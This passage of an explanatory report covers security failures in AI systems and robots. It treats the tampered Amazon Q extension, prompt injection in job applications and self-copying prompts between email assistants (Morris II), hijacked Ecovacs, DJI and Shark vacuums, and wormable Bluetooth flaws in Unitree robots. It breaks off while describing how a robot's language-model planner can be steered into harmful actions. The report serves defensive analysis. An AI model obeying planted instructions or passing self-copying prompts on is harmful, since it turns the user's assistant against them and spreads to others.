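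Some of Poison Fountain's supporters reply that if advanced AI could end humanity, delaying it is worth some bad software. One commenter argued that every period in which AI is worse leaves more time for "a real action". Others answered that people should already know not to trust a language model with anything critical. That excuses the saboteurs too easily, because a driver who should have checked his brakes is still a victim if someone has cut them. As for the argument for delay, nobody has shown that poisoning slows AI research, or that it doesn't instead leave the world with models that are equally powerful but less reliable, which would be a bad outcome for someone who fears AI.

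### The Amazon Q case

In July 2025 an outsider put destructive instructions into a released version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The outsider altered the assistant's software directly and so did not need to influence its training.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud-computing division, explains how the change got in. The system that builds the extension held an access token, a credential that lets one program act on another, with broader permissions than necessary. The outsider used this token to add malicious code to the public repository where Amazon keeps the extension's source. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a catalogue entry from Spain's national cybersecurity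 institute, the code was meant to call the assistant's command-line program whenever a programmer opened the extension.

AWS does not say how many people received the code. Anyone who installed version 1.84.0 before AWS withdrew it would have had a copy. Other developers could also have included the code in their own products, and AWS tells them in its bulletin to update these.

The code did no harm because a syntax error stopped the call to the assistant from working. AWS says that this prevented any change to its services or to customers' systems. Amazon's checks had not stopped the code, and the attacker may have made the error by accident or on purpose. INCIBE rates the severity as medium, 5.1 out of 10, which is reasonable for code that could not work but is a poor guide to how bad a working version would have been.

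Amazon first said only that a change "was attempted" and that it did not affect any users, according to thenote.app's copy of the original wording, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). Two days later, Amazon updated the statement to acknowledge that it had distributed the malicious code. Both versions are consistent with nobody having been harmed, but only the second told customers that the code might still be on their computers.

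In response, Amazon cancelled and replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. The bulletin says the company took "all necessary mitigation steps", but doesn't say whether a person must now approve outside changes before a release.

The outsider reportedly described the act as a protest against Amazon's weak security. Amazon calls the person a "threat actor" and mentions no motive. If the report is right, this was sabotage as protest, and the complaint had some basis because the token was too powerful. But a security researcher could have made the same point by reporting the token to Amazon, or at most by adding a harmless line of text. Instead, the outsider sent destructive instructions to programmers who had no say in how Amazon managed its credentials.

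Amazon reported a different weakness in some of its coding tools in June 2026. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a malicious project folder could make the tools run commands automatically if a user opened the folder and agreed to trust it. An attacker did not need access to Amazon's repository. The flaw affected versions of the underlying software before 1.65.0.

### Prompt injection and prompts that copy themselves

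Prompt injection also relies on an AI system reading a stranger's material, but it doesn't require a conventional software flaw. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any document the user wants it to read as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions in that text it should follow. If a recruiter asks an assistant to summarise 50 job applications and one contains a hidden instruction to recommend that candidate, the assistant may follow it.

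Unlike data poisoning, planted instructions don't change the model, and their effect usually ends when the assistant stops reading them. An attacker also doesn't have to wait months for a company to train a new model. The possible harm depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only writes summaries can produce a misleading summary, but one that can delete files or send money can do so on the attacker's orders.

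As a defence, some companies run a second model, such as Meta's Llama Prompt Guard, which Wilkowski mentions, to look for suspicious instructions. They can also limit what an assistant may do, or make it ask the user before it does anything hard to undo. Limits and approval requests help even when the assistant follows a planted instruction, though a user who gets 30 requests a day will probably stop reading them.

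Wilkowski doubts that prompt injection is a sensible form of protest. He argues that an attack affects one user or one system, the company eventually updates its protections, and the tools remain as useful as before. He adds that taking over strangers' software hardly belongs to the noble tradition of civil disobedience. He slightly understates the reach of an attack, since many assistants may read the same popular web page, but he is right that the user is the immediate victim.

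A planted prompt could spread further if it told an assistant to copy it into whatever the assistant writes next. If the assistant answers email, its reply would carry the prompt to another person, whose own assistant may read it and pass it on. This is the same kind of infection as when robots alter other robots, but it spreads through ordinary language. In 2024 the researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a self-copying prompt among AI email assistants in a test environment. They called it Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm.

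How widely a prompt of this kind would spread depends on how many other assistants each affected one infects. Suppose an assistant sends the prompt to 20 people, and one in ten of them has an assistant that reads and obeys it. Each case then leads to two more, so the number of new cases doubles at every step until there are too few unaffected assistants left. If only one in 25 has an assistant that obeys, each case leads to an average of 0.8 new cases, and the outbreak dies out. Requiring a person to approve every outgoing message could easily reduce the spread by that much. So could the variety of assistants in use, since a prompt that works on one often fails on another.

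It is unclear whether any self-copying prompt has spread between strangers' systems outside a test. Outsiders can see little of what happens in private mailboxes, and a company that discovered an outbreak among its customers might prefer to fix it quietly.

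## Robot vacuums taken over through the maker's cloud

Robot vacuums, like the hospital robot, can take commands through the maker's cloud service. Many have a camera and keep a map of the home, so a stranger who can send commands through the same servers can look around indoors and drive the vacuum. In 2024 strangers did this to Ecovacs vacuums in several American homes. In 2026 two people examining their own vacuums, one made by DJI and the other by Shark, found they could reach thousands of other people's.

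### Identity and permission

A server that handles a million robots must identify each one that connects. Makers commonly give each robot a private key (a long secret number) and a certificate (a digital document that links the robot's identity to a matching public key). When the robot connects, it uses the private key to sign a new piece of data, and the server checks the signature against the public key. Only that robot, or someone who has extracted its key, can produce a valid signature. An owner's phone app usually logs in with a password instead, and the server gives it a token to send with each later request.

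The server has to check who is connecting (authentication) and what that robot or person may do (authorisation). Robot 1001 needs to read orders addressed to it and report its own battery level. It has no reason to read messages meant for robot 1002 in another family's house, or to send it orders. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares this to each vacuum having its own private inbox in the cloud. If the server confirms that robot 1001 is genuine but then lets it use every inbox, anyone with one genuine credential can reach the whole fleet, even if each robot has a different credential.

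### Abuse through the speakers

In May 2024 Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard something like a broken-up radio signal coming from his Ecovacs Deebot X2. According to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024), he opened the Ecovacs app and saw that someone outside his household was using the robot's live camera and remote control. He took it for a glitch and rebooted the robot. The sound returned as a voice shouting racial slurs, so he switched the robot off and put it in the garage.

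Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that another X2 chased a dog around a Los Angeles home the same day while a voice shouted abuse through the robot's speakers. Five days later, an X2 in El Paso, Texas, shouted slurs until its owners unplugged it. The Australian broadcaster ABC News uncovered the attacks but could not establish how many robots the hackers had accessed.

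Nobody is known to have claimed responsibility. Swenson thought the voice sounded like a teenager's, and Digital Trends guessed that the culprit was a bored teenager. The reports describe racial abuse of strangers but no declared cause, and nothing in them suggests that the intruders objected to robots or to Ecovacs.

Ecovacs blamed a "credential stuffing event" for the takeovers, according to The Verge's *Hackers took over robovacs to chase pets and yell slurs* (2024). In credential stuffing, an attacker takes usernames and passwords stolen from one website and tries them on others, which works because many people reuse passwords. If that is what happened, the attackers logged in with valid passwords, and each stolen password exposed only the robots in one account.

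PC Gamer reports that the abuse continued after Swenson changed his password. This counts against the company's explanation but doesn't refute it, because some services leave an app logged in after a password change. If Ecovacs's did, the intruder could have kept his access, and Ecovacs would share the blame, since owners reasonably expect a new password to lock everyone else out.

Security researchers had also warned the company about significant flaws in its robots and app before the attacks, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024). One of the flaws, later catalogued in GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329*, was that parts of the phone app did not properly check the certificates of the servers they connected to. An app has to authenticate the server, just as the server has to authenticate the user, because otherwise the app can send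 its owner's data to an impostor. The catalogue entry's references include a talk at a hackers' congress in Germany in December 2023, about five months before the attacks.

There is little evidence that the attackers got in through these flaws. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes two more. The software contained a fixed encryption key, and the devices installed updates without checking whether anyone had altered them, so an attacker could send a malicious update. But the advisory's list of affected models does not include the X2. In an earlier test, ABC News took over a nearby Ecovacs robot by Bluetooth, but that method would have required a lone attacker to be in both Minnesota and Los Angeles on the same day. Access over the internet is much more likely, whether through stolen passwords or some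 other weakness.

### A games controller and 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to drive his new robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. The vacuum was a Romo, made by DJI, a Chinese drone maker that began selling vacuums in 2025. With the help of an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and wrote an app that connected to them using his own robot's security token. In early 2026 he found that the servers gave him an owner's access to roughly 7,000 vacuums.

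He demonstrated this to a reporter from The Verge for the article *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. In nine minutes, his laptop in Barcelona catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries. The reporter gave him the serial number of a Romo that a colleague had been reviewing, and from that alone he could tell that it was cleaning the living room and had 80 per cent of its battery left. He also obtained an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

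Azdoufal says he could also drive the robots, watch through their cameras and listen through their microphones, and that he had tested this with a friend. The reporter did not see him do it to a stranger's vacuum. DJI had blocked this access by the time of the demonstration, so he could not steer the colleague's robot or see through its camera. Headlines about an army of 7,000 robots therefore go somewhat beyond what anyone independently confirmed, though DJI acknowledged that access to live video was theoretically possible.

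About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the problem the previous week. It later said that it had released a first patch on 8 February but had not applied it to every server, and that a second patch on 10 February completed the fix. Owners did not need to install anything. By the morning after the demonstration, Azdoufal's app could no longer reach any robots, including his own.

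DJI also said that its robots had always encrypted the data they sent to its servers. DroneXL (2026) calls this true but irrelevant. Encryption stops people from reading a message they intercept between the robot and the server, but Azdoufal was a customer with a genuine token, so the server sent him other people's messages in readable form. The Romo already held three security certifications, according to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, but these had not prevented the fault.

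In the same statement, DJI says it found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. But it told The Verge that researchers testing their own devices accounted for nearly all the activity, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". Outsiders can't check either version because DJI holds the server records. The company says it found the fault itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts.

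Azdoufal went public before DJI had finished fixing the fault, arguing that following the usual rules would have left it open for longer. DJI does not seem to have held this against him. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that he was told of a $30,000 reward, although the company did not make clear which of his findings it was for.

### One certificate, a region of Shark vacuums

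SharkNinja, the Massachusetts company that makes Shark vacuums, had the same kind of fault, but it affected many more robots. A security researcher who uses the name tokay0 opened a vacuum he had bought and extracted its certificate. SharkNinja runs its cloud service on Amazon's servers, which are divided into separate regions. The certificate's permissions should have covered only that vacuum, but they covered every Shark device in its region.

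The robots also had a feature that ran commands sent from the cloud with root access. To test the combination, tokay0 bought a second Shark of a different model. He used the first vacuum's certificate to take control of the second through the cloud and watched its camera feed while it drove around. An intruder could also have read the stored map of a home and its Wi-Fi password, which the vacuums kept unencrypted.

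Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), explains in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) why testing one part at a time could miss such a fault. A tester who examined only the robot would learn that its owner could extract its certificate, which sounds harmless. The tester would discover the danger only by trying that certificate on the cloud service and seeing what it gives access to.

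The second vacuum's own certificate had the correct, narrow permissions, but this did not protect it because only the permissions on the sender's certificate mattered. Reports disagree about the age of the second vacuum's firmware. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) says it was much newer, and that tokay0 suspects SharkNinja had corrected the permissions for newer certificates but left the old ones alone. CyberInsider says it was older, which would suggest that the mistake was introduced later. In either case, an attacker needed only one vacuum with the faulty permissions.

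tokay0 also monitored the messages in one region for 24 hours. He saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices, or 44 per cent, sent a reply associated with the command feature. This is not a count of hacked robots. The reply indicates that a vacuum has the feature, and therefore that someone with a suitable certificate could probably have sent it commands. It doesn't show that anyone did. Nor is it a count of exposed cameras, since some Shark models don't have one.

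The figure probably underestimates how many vacuums were vulnerable, because it leaves out any that were switched off that day and those in every other region SharkNinja uses. Multiplying it by the number of Amazon's regions would be wrong, though, because nobody outside the company seems to know how its vacuums are spread among them.

It is less clear how tokay0 got the replies. The Hacker News says he watched messages go by, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* says the vacuums "replied to a command probe". If he sent a probe to hundreds of thousands of strangers' vacuums, he did more than test his own. Both outlets say he tried the takeover itself only on vacuums he had bought.

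### Four months and a week

By tokay0's account, he sent SharkNinja the details on 11 March 2026, and the company acknowledged them the next day. In late April it said the report was under review. On 3 July it promised him a completion date within a week but did not provide one, and on 13 July he published his method without the scripts that would have made it easy to copy. SharkNinja fixed the fault on 20 July and told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the problem. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) found no public evidence that criminals had used the fault.

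The company took more than four months to fix the fault, and the fix came a week after the public learned of it. The fix may already have been nearly ready, given what the company said on 3 July, but publication probably sped it up. This supports researchers who say that makers act faster under public pressure. During that week, however, anyone who had read the method and owned a suitable vacuum had most of what they needed to exploit the fault.

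SharkNinja could have found the mistake without tokay0, because Amazon offers its customers an automatic check for permissions this broad and rates the problem as critical. The repair was simple in principle, since SharkNinja could replace the permissions once on the server for every certificate that used them. Someone can presumably still unscrew a Shark vacuum and take out its certificate, but the certificate should now give access only to that vacuum.

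### What each fault exposed

| | Ecovacs, 2024 | DJI Romo, 2026 | Shark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Unclear; the company blamed reused passwords | One robot's token gave access to other owners' robots | One robot's certificate could command others in its region |
| Robots exposed | Unknown; reports describe attacks in three places | About 7,000 | Probably at least 674,000 |
| What an intruder could see or move | Camera, speaker and wheels | Floor plans and cleaning status; reportedly also camera, microphone and wheels | Camera on some models, map, Wi-Fi password and wheels |
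| What owners had to do | Change reused passwords; some other models needed new firmware | Nothing | Nothing after the fix; until then, disconnect the robot to be safe |
| Known misuse | Yes | None confirmed | None known |

The only confirmed victims were in the Ecovacs case, which had the fewest robots known to be affected. Those intruders wanted to frighten people, so their victims noticed. Someone who wanted to spy through a camera would have kept quiet, and the owner might never have found out. The lack of known misuse of DJI and Shark robots is therefore only moderately reassuring.

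A fix on the server can protect every robot at once, even those whose owners haven't heard about the flaw. Unitree made a similar fix to its cloud service in July 2026, adding a missing check on who owned a robot. Firmware fixes take longer, because a vacuum that is switched off can't update until someone turns it on. But a server fix can also be incomplete, as DJI's first patch was.

The central control that allows such a quick repair also caused the exposure. One mistake in SharkNinja's permissions put hundreds of thousands of homes at risk, and no owner could correct it. Owners could protect themselves only by taking the vacuum off the Wi-Fi, which meant giving up the app, the schedule and the maps. Few would have done that before July, since SharkNinja had not told them about the problem.

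Tom's Hardware says that such failures have increased interest in vacuums that work entirely offline. Nobody can reach them through the maker's servers, but the maker can't repair them that way either. Shuttleworth's less drastic recommendation is that makers stop storing or sending private information the product doesn't need. A vacuum that stored its map only on the device could still receive commands through the cloud, but an intruder on the maker's servers would at least not find a floor plan there.

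The Verge reports that when South Korean government agencies examined robot vacuums in 2025, they found camera or photo flaws in models from Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal, while Samsung and LG scored well. American policy has focused more on where the vacuums are made, though US manufacture would not have changed the permissions on SharkNinja's certificates. The Federal Communications Commission has banned foreign-made robot vacuums, and an expert quoted by Consumer Reports says that makers who apply for an exemption are not asked about encryption or authentication.

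## Bluetooth flaws that spread between Unitree robots

In 2025, an attacker standing near a Unitree robot could take it over by Bluetooth, even if its owner had taken it off the Wi-Fi. Unitree makes four-legged robots, including the Go2 and B2, and humanoids, including the G1 and H1. Researchers have published two ways to get root access to them over Bluetooth, UniPwn in 2025 and UniBLEed in 2026. Both could in principle spread from robot to robot with no human help.

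### UniPwn

During setup, Unitree's robots, like many others, receive the name and password of their owner's Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that this setup service let a stranger take complete control of the Go2, B2, G1 and H1. The magazine knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory on one of the flaws, credits Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov with the discovery.

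The service encrypted its messages, but all the affected robots used the same secret key. Anyone who learned the key from one robot could pass as an authorised user of any other. The service also did not check the Wi-Fi details it received, so an attacker could include commands in them, which the robot ran with root access. The models shared these faults because Unitree derives all its firmware from the same original code, according to GCVE's *Unitree Multiple Robotic Products Command Injection* (2025).

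A proper login would have kept strangers out, but as AHA! points out, anyone with a legitimate login could still have gained root access until Unitree also fixed the unchecked input.

The official severity scores somewhat understate the danger. The security site BeyondMachines lists four CVE numbers for UniPwn, with scores from 4.7 to 8.2 out of 10. Each score covers one flaw, but an attacker would use several together. CVE-2025-35027, for example, was scored 7.3 on the assumption that the attacker can already log in. AHA! calls this "somewhat misleading", because the login gave almost no protection.

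The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could install a hidden program that sends out the robot's data and blocks firmware updates. In that respect UniPwn was worse than the vacuum faults, because Unitree could not repair such a robot with an update.

An infected robot could also search for other Unitree robots in range and take them over. AHA! describes a hypothetical robot sent into a hostage situation, where a person inside takes control of it and walks it close enough to other robots to infect them. Unitree's robots are reportedly used in hostage situations and bomb disposal. Nottinghamshire police in England had begun testing a Go2, and Makris says he tried to warn them before publication but they ignored him.

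The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw as not "automatable" in the GCVE record, which seems to contradict the claim that it is wormable. CISA gave no reason in the record, but it may have meant that an attacker can't search the internet for robots that respond only over Bluetooth, so someone has to get near the first one. That obstacle mostly disappears once an infected robot is near others.

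### Unitree's reply

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, the company indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum reported that Unitree stopped replying that month. The researchers published UniPwn on 20 September.

The researchers had given Unitree 129 days, longer than the 90 that many researchers allow. Their case for publishing is weaker because Makris had already posted the shared key on X in July, about two months after the first contact. The September release also included working code but no fix. Still, they had little reason to keep waiting after Unitree talked of years and then stopped responding.

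Unitree responded on LinkedIn on 29 September. It said that "some users" had discovered security problems, that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and that updates would follow soon. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix its flaw. Owners were therefore still exposed more than two weeks after the attack became public, though this doesn't prove Unitree's statement false, since it had said only that updates would come soon.

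Makris had earlier found a backdoor in an older Unitree robot, the Go1. He asked whether the company was introducing such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and said that "both answers are equally bad". Nothing about UniPwn points to intent. Using the same key in every device is a common mistake, and CISA found a fixed encryption key in Ecovacs vacuums too. Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, complained that Unitree had also ignored earlier reports, "as other manufacturers do".

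In the meantime, he advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that anyone who wanted to secure one properly would have to hack it, which most owners cannot do.

### UniBLEed

Unitree seems to have replaced the shared key by the following year, because the next attack required a key specific to each robot. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme published that attack, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme had spent about three months examining the G1.

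According to the Russian magazine Хакер, he reproduced the flaws on four robots, and they affect one hardware revision of the G1 EDU, a version of the G1, with firmware from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of his write-up, which describes root access to "any" G1 within Bluetooth range.

UniBLEed has two CVE numbers. One of them, CVE-2026-76639, is for a flaw in a program behind the robot's AI chat feature. The program did not properly restrict which files a user could reach, so an attacker on the same network as the robot could run code with root access. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that this attacker has to connect by cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi access point.

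CVE-2026-76640 covers the Bluetooth attack. The G1 accepted an opening request from any device in range without pairing, the step that normally authorizes two devices to communicate. To get further, an attacker needed the robot's secret key. According to Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”*, any registered user could get the key from Unitree's cloud service with just the robot's serial number. The service did not check whether the user owned the robot, much as DJI's and Shark's servers did not check whether customers owned the vacuums they were accessing.

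With the key, Laflamme could gain root access by combining several other faults, including the chat flaw and an error in how the Bluetooth software handled memory. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, the advisory for CVE-2026-76640, rates the vulnerability 7.7 out of 10. Both attacks give the attacker control of the onboard computer that runs the motors, cameras and speaker.

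An attacker using UniBLEed had to be close to the robot, but other researchers had already found a way to attack remotely. The programme of the German hackers' association CCC describes a talk by Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, who say that a flaw in Unitree's cloud let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

### What Unitree has fixed

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. After that, an attacker needed either access to the account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier.

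Fixing the flaws on the robot itself required new firmware. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no guidance from Unitree as of 28 August confirming which release fixed them. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 four days later. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., this version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it, and nobody else appears to have published a test. Owners should still install it because older versions are known to be vulnerable.

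Unitree treated Laflamme much better than it had treated Makris and his colleagues. He praised its security team for responding quickly, and the company paid him for his findings. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported a reward of $6,700, while Fakti.bg reported $5,000, which may leave out a later payment. Unitree also fixed the most dangerous part of UniBLEed before the public heard of it, whereas it had no fix ready when UniPwn became public. This one case doesn't settle whether Unitree has changed its habits.

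### The test on two robots

Laflamme calls UniBLEed wormable, and he tested this with two G1s in the same room. After he had compromised one, it could attack the other automatically, which shows that a G1 has the radio and computing power to carry out the attack. The claim that UniPwn is wormable is apparently still only a plausible inference, because its published demonstration did not involve spreading.

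However, a test with two robots can only show one robot infecting another. It doesn't establish whether the second robot would have infected a third, how often the attack fails, or whether it works through a wall or while the robots are walking past each other. It also doesn't show how the attack would spread through a group in which robots run different firmware and some are switched off.

Since the July fix, an infected G1 that comes within range of another owner's G1 can no longer get that robot's key from the cloud, so UniBLEed should no longer spread between owners unless the attacker collected keys beforehand. It might still spread within a company's fleet if all the robots are linked to one account and the attacker has gained access to it. UniPwn is harder to contain because robots with the vulnerable firmware all accept the same publicly known key. Unitree cannot stop it from spreading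 through changes to its servers, so every vulnerable robot needs an update.

### When an infection grows and when it fades

As with self-copying prompts, an infection grows or fades depending on how many new cases each one leads to. Epidemiologists call the average R, and for robots it is roughly:

R = robots met × share of them vulnerable × chance that an attack succeeds

Nobody has measured these quantities for Unitree's robots, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose an infected robot meets five others, all vulnerable, and each attack has a 60 per cent chance of success. Then R = 5 × 1 × 0.6 = 3. On average, one infected robot infects three more, which infect nine, which infect 27.

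If owners patch a fraction *f* of the robots, only 1 − *f* remain vulnerable, and R falls to 3 × (1 − *f*). An infection fades when R is below 1, which happens once owners have patched more than two-thirds of the robots.

| Share of robots patched | R | Average new infections at the fourth step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 81 |
| Half | 1.5 | About 5 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 1 |
| Four fifths | 0.6 | About 0.1 |

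Owners therefore don't have to patch every robot to stop an outbreak, though it can still do some harm before it fades. When R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches 1/(1 − R) robots on average. That average is 2.5 when owners have patched 80 per cent of robots, but 10 when they have patched 70 per cent, just above the minimum needed to stop an outbreak.

The other two terms can be much smaller than in this example. A G1 that works alone in a university laboratory meets no other robots, so its R is zero whatever its firmware. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly says that UniPwn's real spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots.

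The formula works best for robots that keep moving and meeting new ones. It is misleading for robots that stay within range of each other, for example in a storeroom. Suppose six robots share a room and the owner has patched four of them. If an attacker infects one of the other two, it has five neighbours but only one is vulnerable, so with a 60 per cent chance of success, R is 0.6. An outbreak with an R below 1 usually fades, but here the infected robot can keep trying the same neighbour. If failures are a matter of luck, such as a poor radio signal, its chance of having succeeded rises to 84 per cent after two attempts and 94 per cent after three, and it will almost certainly infect its neighbour overnight.

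The average can also be too high. If none of the six robots has the patch, R is 3 and the formula gives 13 infected robots after two steps, more than twice the number in the room. The outbreak cannot spread beyond six unless somebody moves a robot or another one comes into range.

A national patching rate would hide this unevenness, because an owner will usually update all the robots at a site or none of them. If 100 sites have six robots each, and 70 sites are fully patched while the other 30 are unpatched, the overall rate is 70 per cent. That is above the threshold, yet an attacker who infects one robot at an unpatched site can expect to infect all six. For a company with its robots in one building, whether any robot is still vulnerable matters more than the percentage patched, because patching 67 per cent of them does very little to protect the rest.

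### A military robot without a login

The Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics, has had simpler flaws. Armed forces and security teams use it. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, describes three high-severity flaws involving version 5.5.0 of the app that controls the robot:

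- CVE-2026-12989: Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could use its administration page without logging in. An intruder could watch through the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop.
- CVE-2026-12990: Someone with a modified version of the app could join a session that was already under way and see the video, without the operator noticing.
- CVE-2026-12991: The robot and the app did not verify each other's messages. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

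The last of these is probably the most dangerous. An operator who notices a robot behaving strangely will reach for the controls, and this attacker can disable them. The robot's safe stop may not help either, because it is designed for faults and obstacles, not for valid commands sent by an intruder.

All three attackers would have to be on the robot's network or close to it, and INCIBE does not suggest that one Vision 60 could infect another. Nine months earlier, INCIBE had published a more serious flaw, which it scored 9.2 out of 10. According to its *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), the robot did not encrypt its commands or check who had sent them, so an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet. The robot accepts remote connections over mobile networks as well as Wi-Fi, which could let someone attack it from further away.

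Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio took part in both rounds of research. It is unclear whether Ghost Robotics fixed the earlier problems before the second round, because the two advisories cover different software versions. According to both, nobody has reported a solution. The company could have updated its military customers privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

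Universal Robots, which makes factory robot arms, responded better than Unitree to a flaw with a higher severity score. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* reports that the flaw, in Universal Robots' software, scored 9.8 and let anyone who could reach a certain service on the robot take control without a login. The company worked with Vera Mens, the researcher who found the flaw, and released a fix. Each factory still has to install it, which may take a long time where stopping a robot stops a production line.

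### A database of robot flaws

Researchers have been finding flaws like these for years. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2017 study that examined more than a dozen robots and found nearly 50 flaws. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them.

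Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the group's first results. Of 1,134 records that it assessed, 897 describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, and only eight require touching the hardware. For the 255 records specific to robots, the group found:

| Finding | Records | Share of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can use the flaw over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
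| Evidence confirms a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| The flaw could have serious physical effects | 81 | 31.8% |

The figure of 81 is the group's own judgment of what could happen, not a count of attacks or injuries. The group also had help from VicOne, a security firm whose researchers run its "Robotic Hacking Village", according to the hacking-contest site CTFtime. A security firm benefits when robot makers worry about security, which is a reason for others to check the judgment, and the open database makes that possible.

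The other 128 records have no confirmed fix, though makers may have repaired some of those flaws without announcing it. Even so, the share of confirmed fixes is much lower than for AI software, where the group confirmed them for 90 per cent of records. Part of the reason may be that a software company can often repair its product centrally, while a robot's owner has to install new firmware.

The number of robot flaws that are open to an attacker without a login, lack a confirmed fix and are physically dangerous can't be determined from the published totals. Of the 255 flaws, 167 are open to an attacker without a login and 128 lack a confirmed fix, so at least 40 must have both properties. The 81 physically dangerous flaws could all fall outside the 167 that need no login, because the two groups add up to less than 255.

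These are also shares of records, not of robots, so a flaw in one obscure prototype counts as much as a flaw in thousands of Go2s, and a robot that nobody has examined doesn't appear. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A maker may therefore have a longer list of known flaws just because more people have examined its robots.

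### Whether anyone has used these flaws

Nobody appears to have documented an attack on a robot in use through UniPwn, UniBLEed or the Vision 60 flaws. INCIBE marks the three flaws it published in 2025 and the three it published in 2026 as not exploited. The GCVE record for UniPwn lists only a proof of concept, and CISA had received no reports of attacks through the Universal Robots flaw when the details came out. Researchers carried out the known break-ins and reported what they found, and no activist group is known to have tried. The strangers who shouted through Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 did attack robots in use, but over the internet and without declaring a cause.

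The same GCVE record includes an automated forecast from late October 2026, which gives a chance of about 2.7 per cent that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days. That is low, though higher than for about 86 per cent of catalogued flaws. The forecast is probably a poor guide here, because such models are trained largely on attacks seen in internet traffic, and a Bluetooth attack on a nearby robot would not appear there.

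The lack of reports is also weaker evidence against a single break-in than against a large outbreak. An attacker with root access can delete the robot's logs, and an owner whose robot restarts for no obvious reason will probably suspect a bug. But if hundreds of robots had infected each other, somebody would most likely have noticed, at least if the attacker had made them do anything.

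## Making a robot's AI model choose a harmful action

An attacker with root access to a robot can drive its motors directly. An attacker can also manipulate the AI model that chooses the robot's actions, so that the robot carries out a harmful plan as if it were an ordinary chore. Researchers at Binghamton University in New York State presented an attack of this kind, and a possible defence, at the 2026 robotics conference IROS.

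### From a spoken request to a moving arm

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to bring an apple to the cutting board and cut it with a knife. The robot converts the speech to text and passes it to a language model, which acts as the planner. The planner writes a task plan, a list of steps that the robot knows how to perform:

1. Find the apple.
2. Pick up the apple.
3. Put the apple on the cutting board.
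4. Find the knife.
5. Grab the knife.
6. Cut the apple.

Gong and colleagues divide the rest of the work among several modules. A perception module locates the apple in the camera image. A policy module chooses an action that fits the current step and what the robot sees, and a control module turns that action into movements the arm's joints can make. The motors then move, the camera records the result, and the robot goes on to the next step. Some newer robots use a single vision-language-action model, which produces the movement directly from the request and the camera image.

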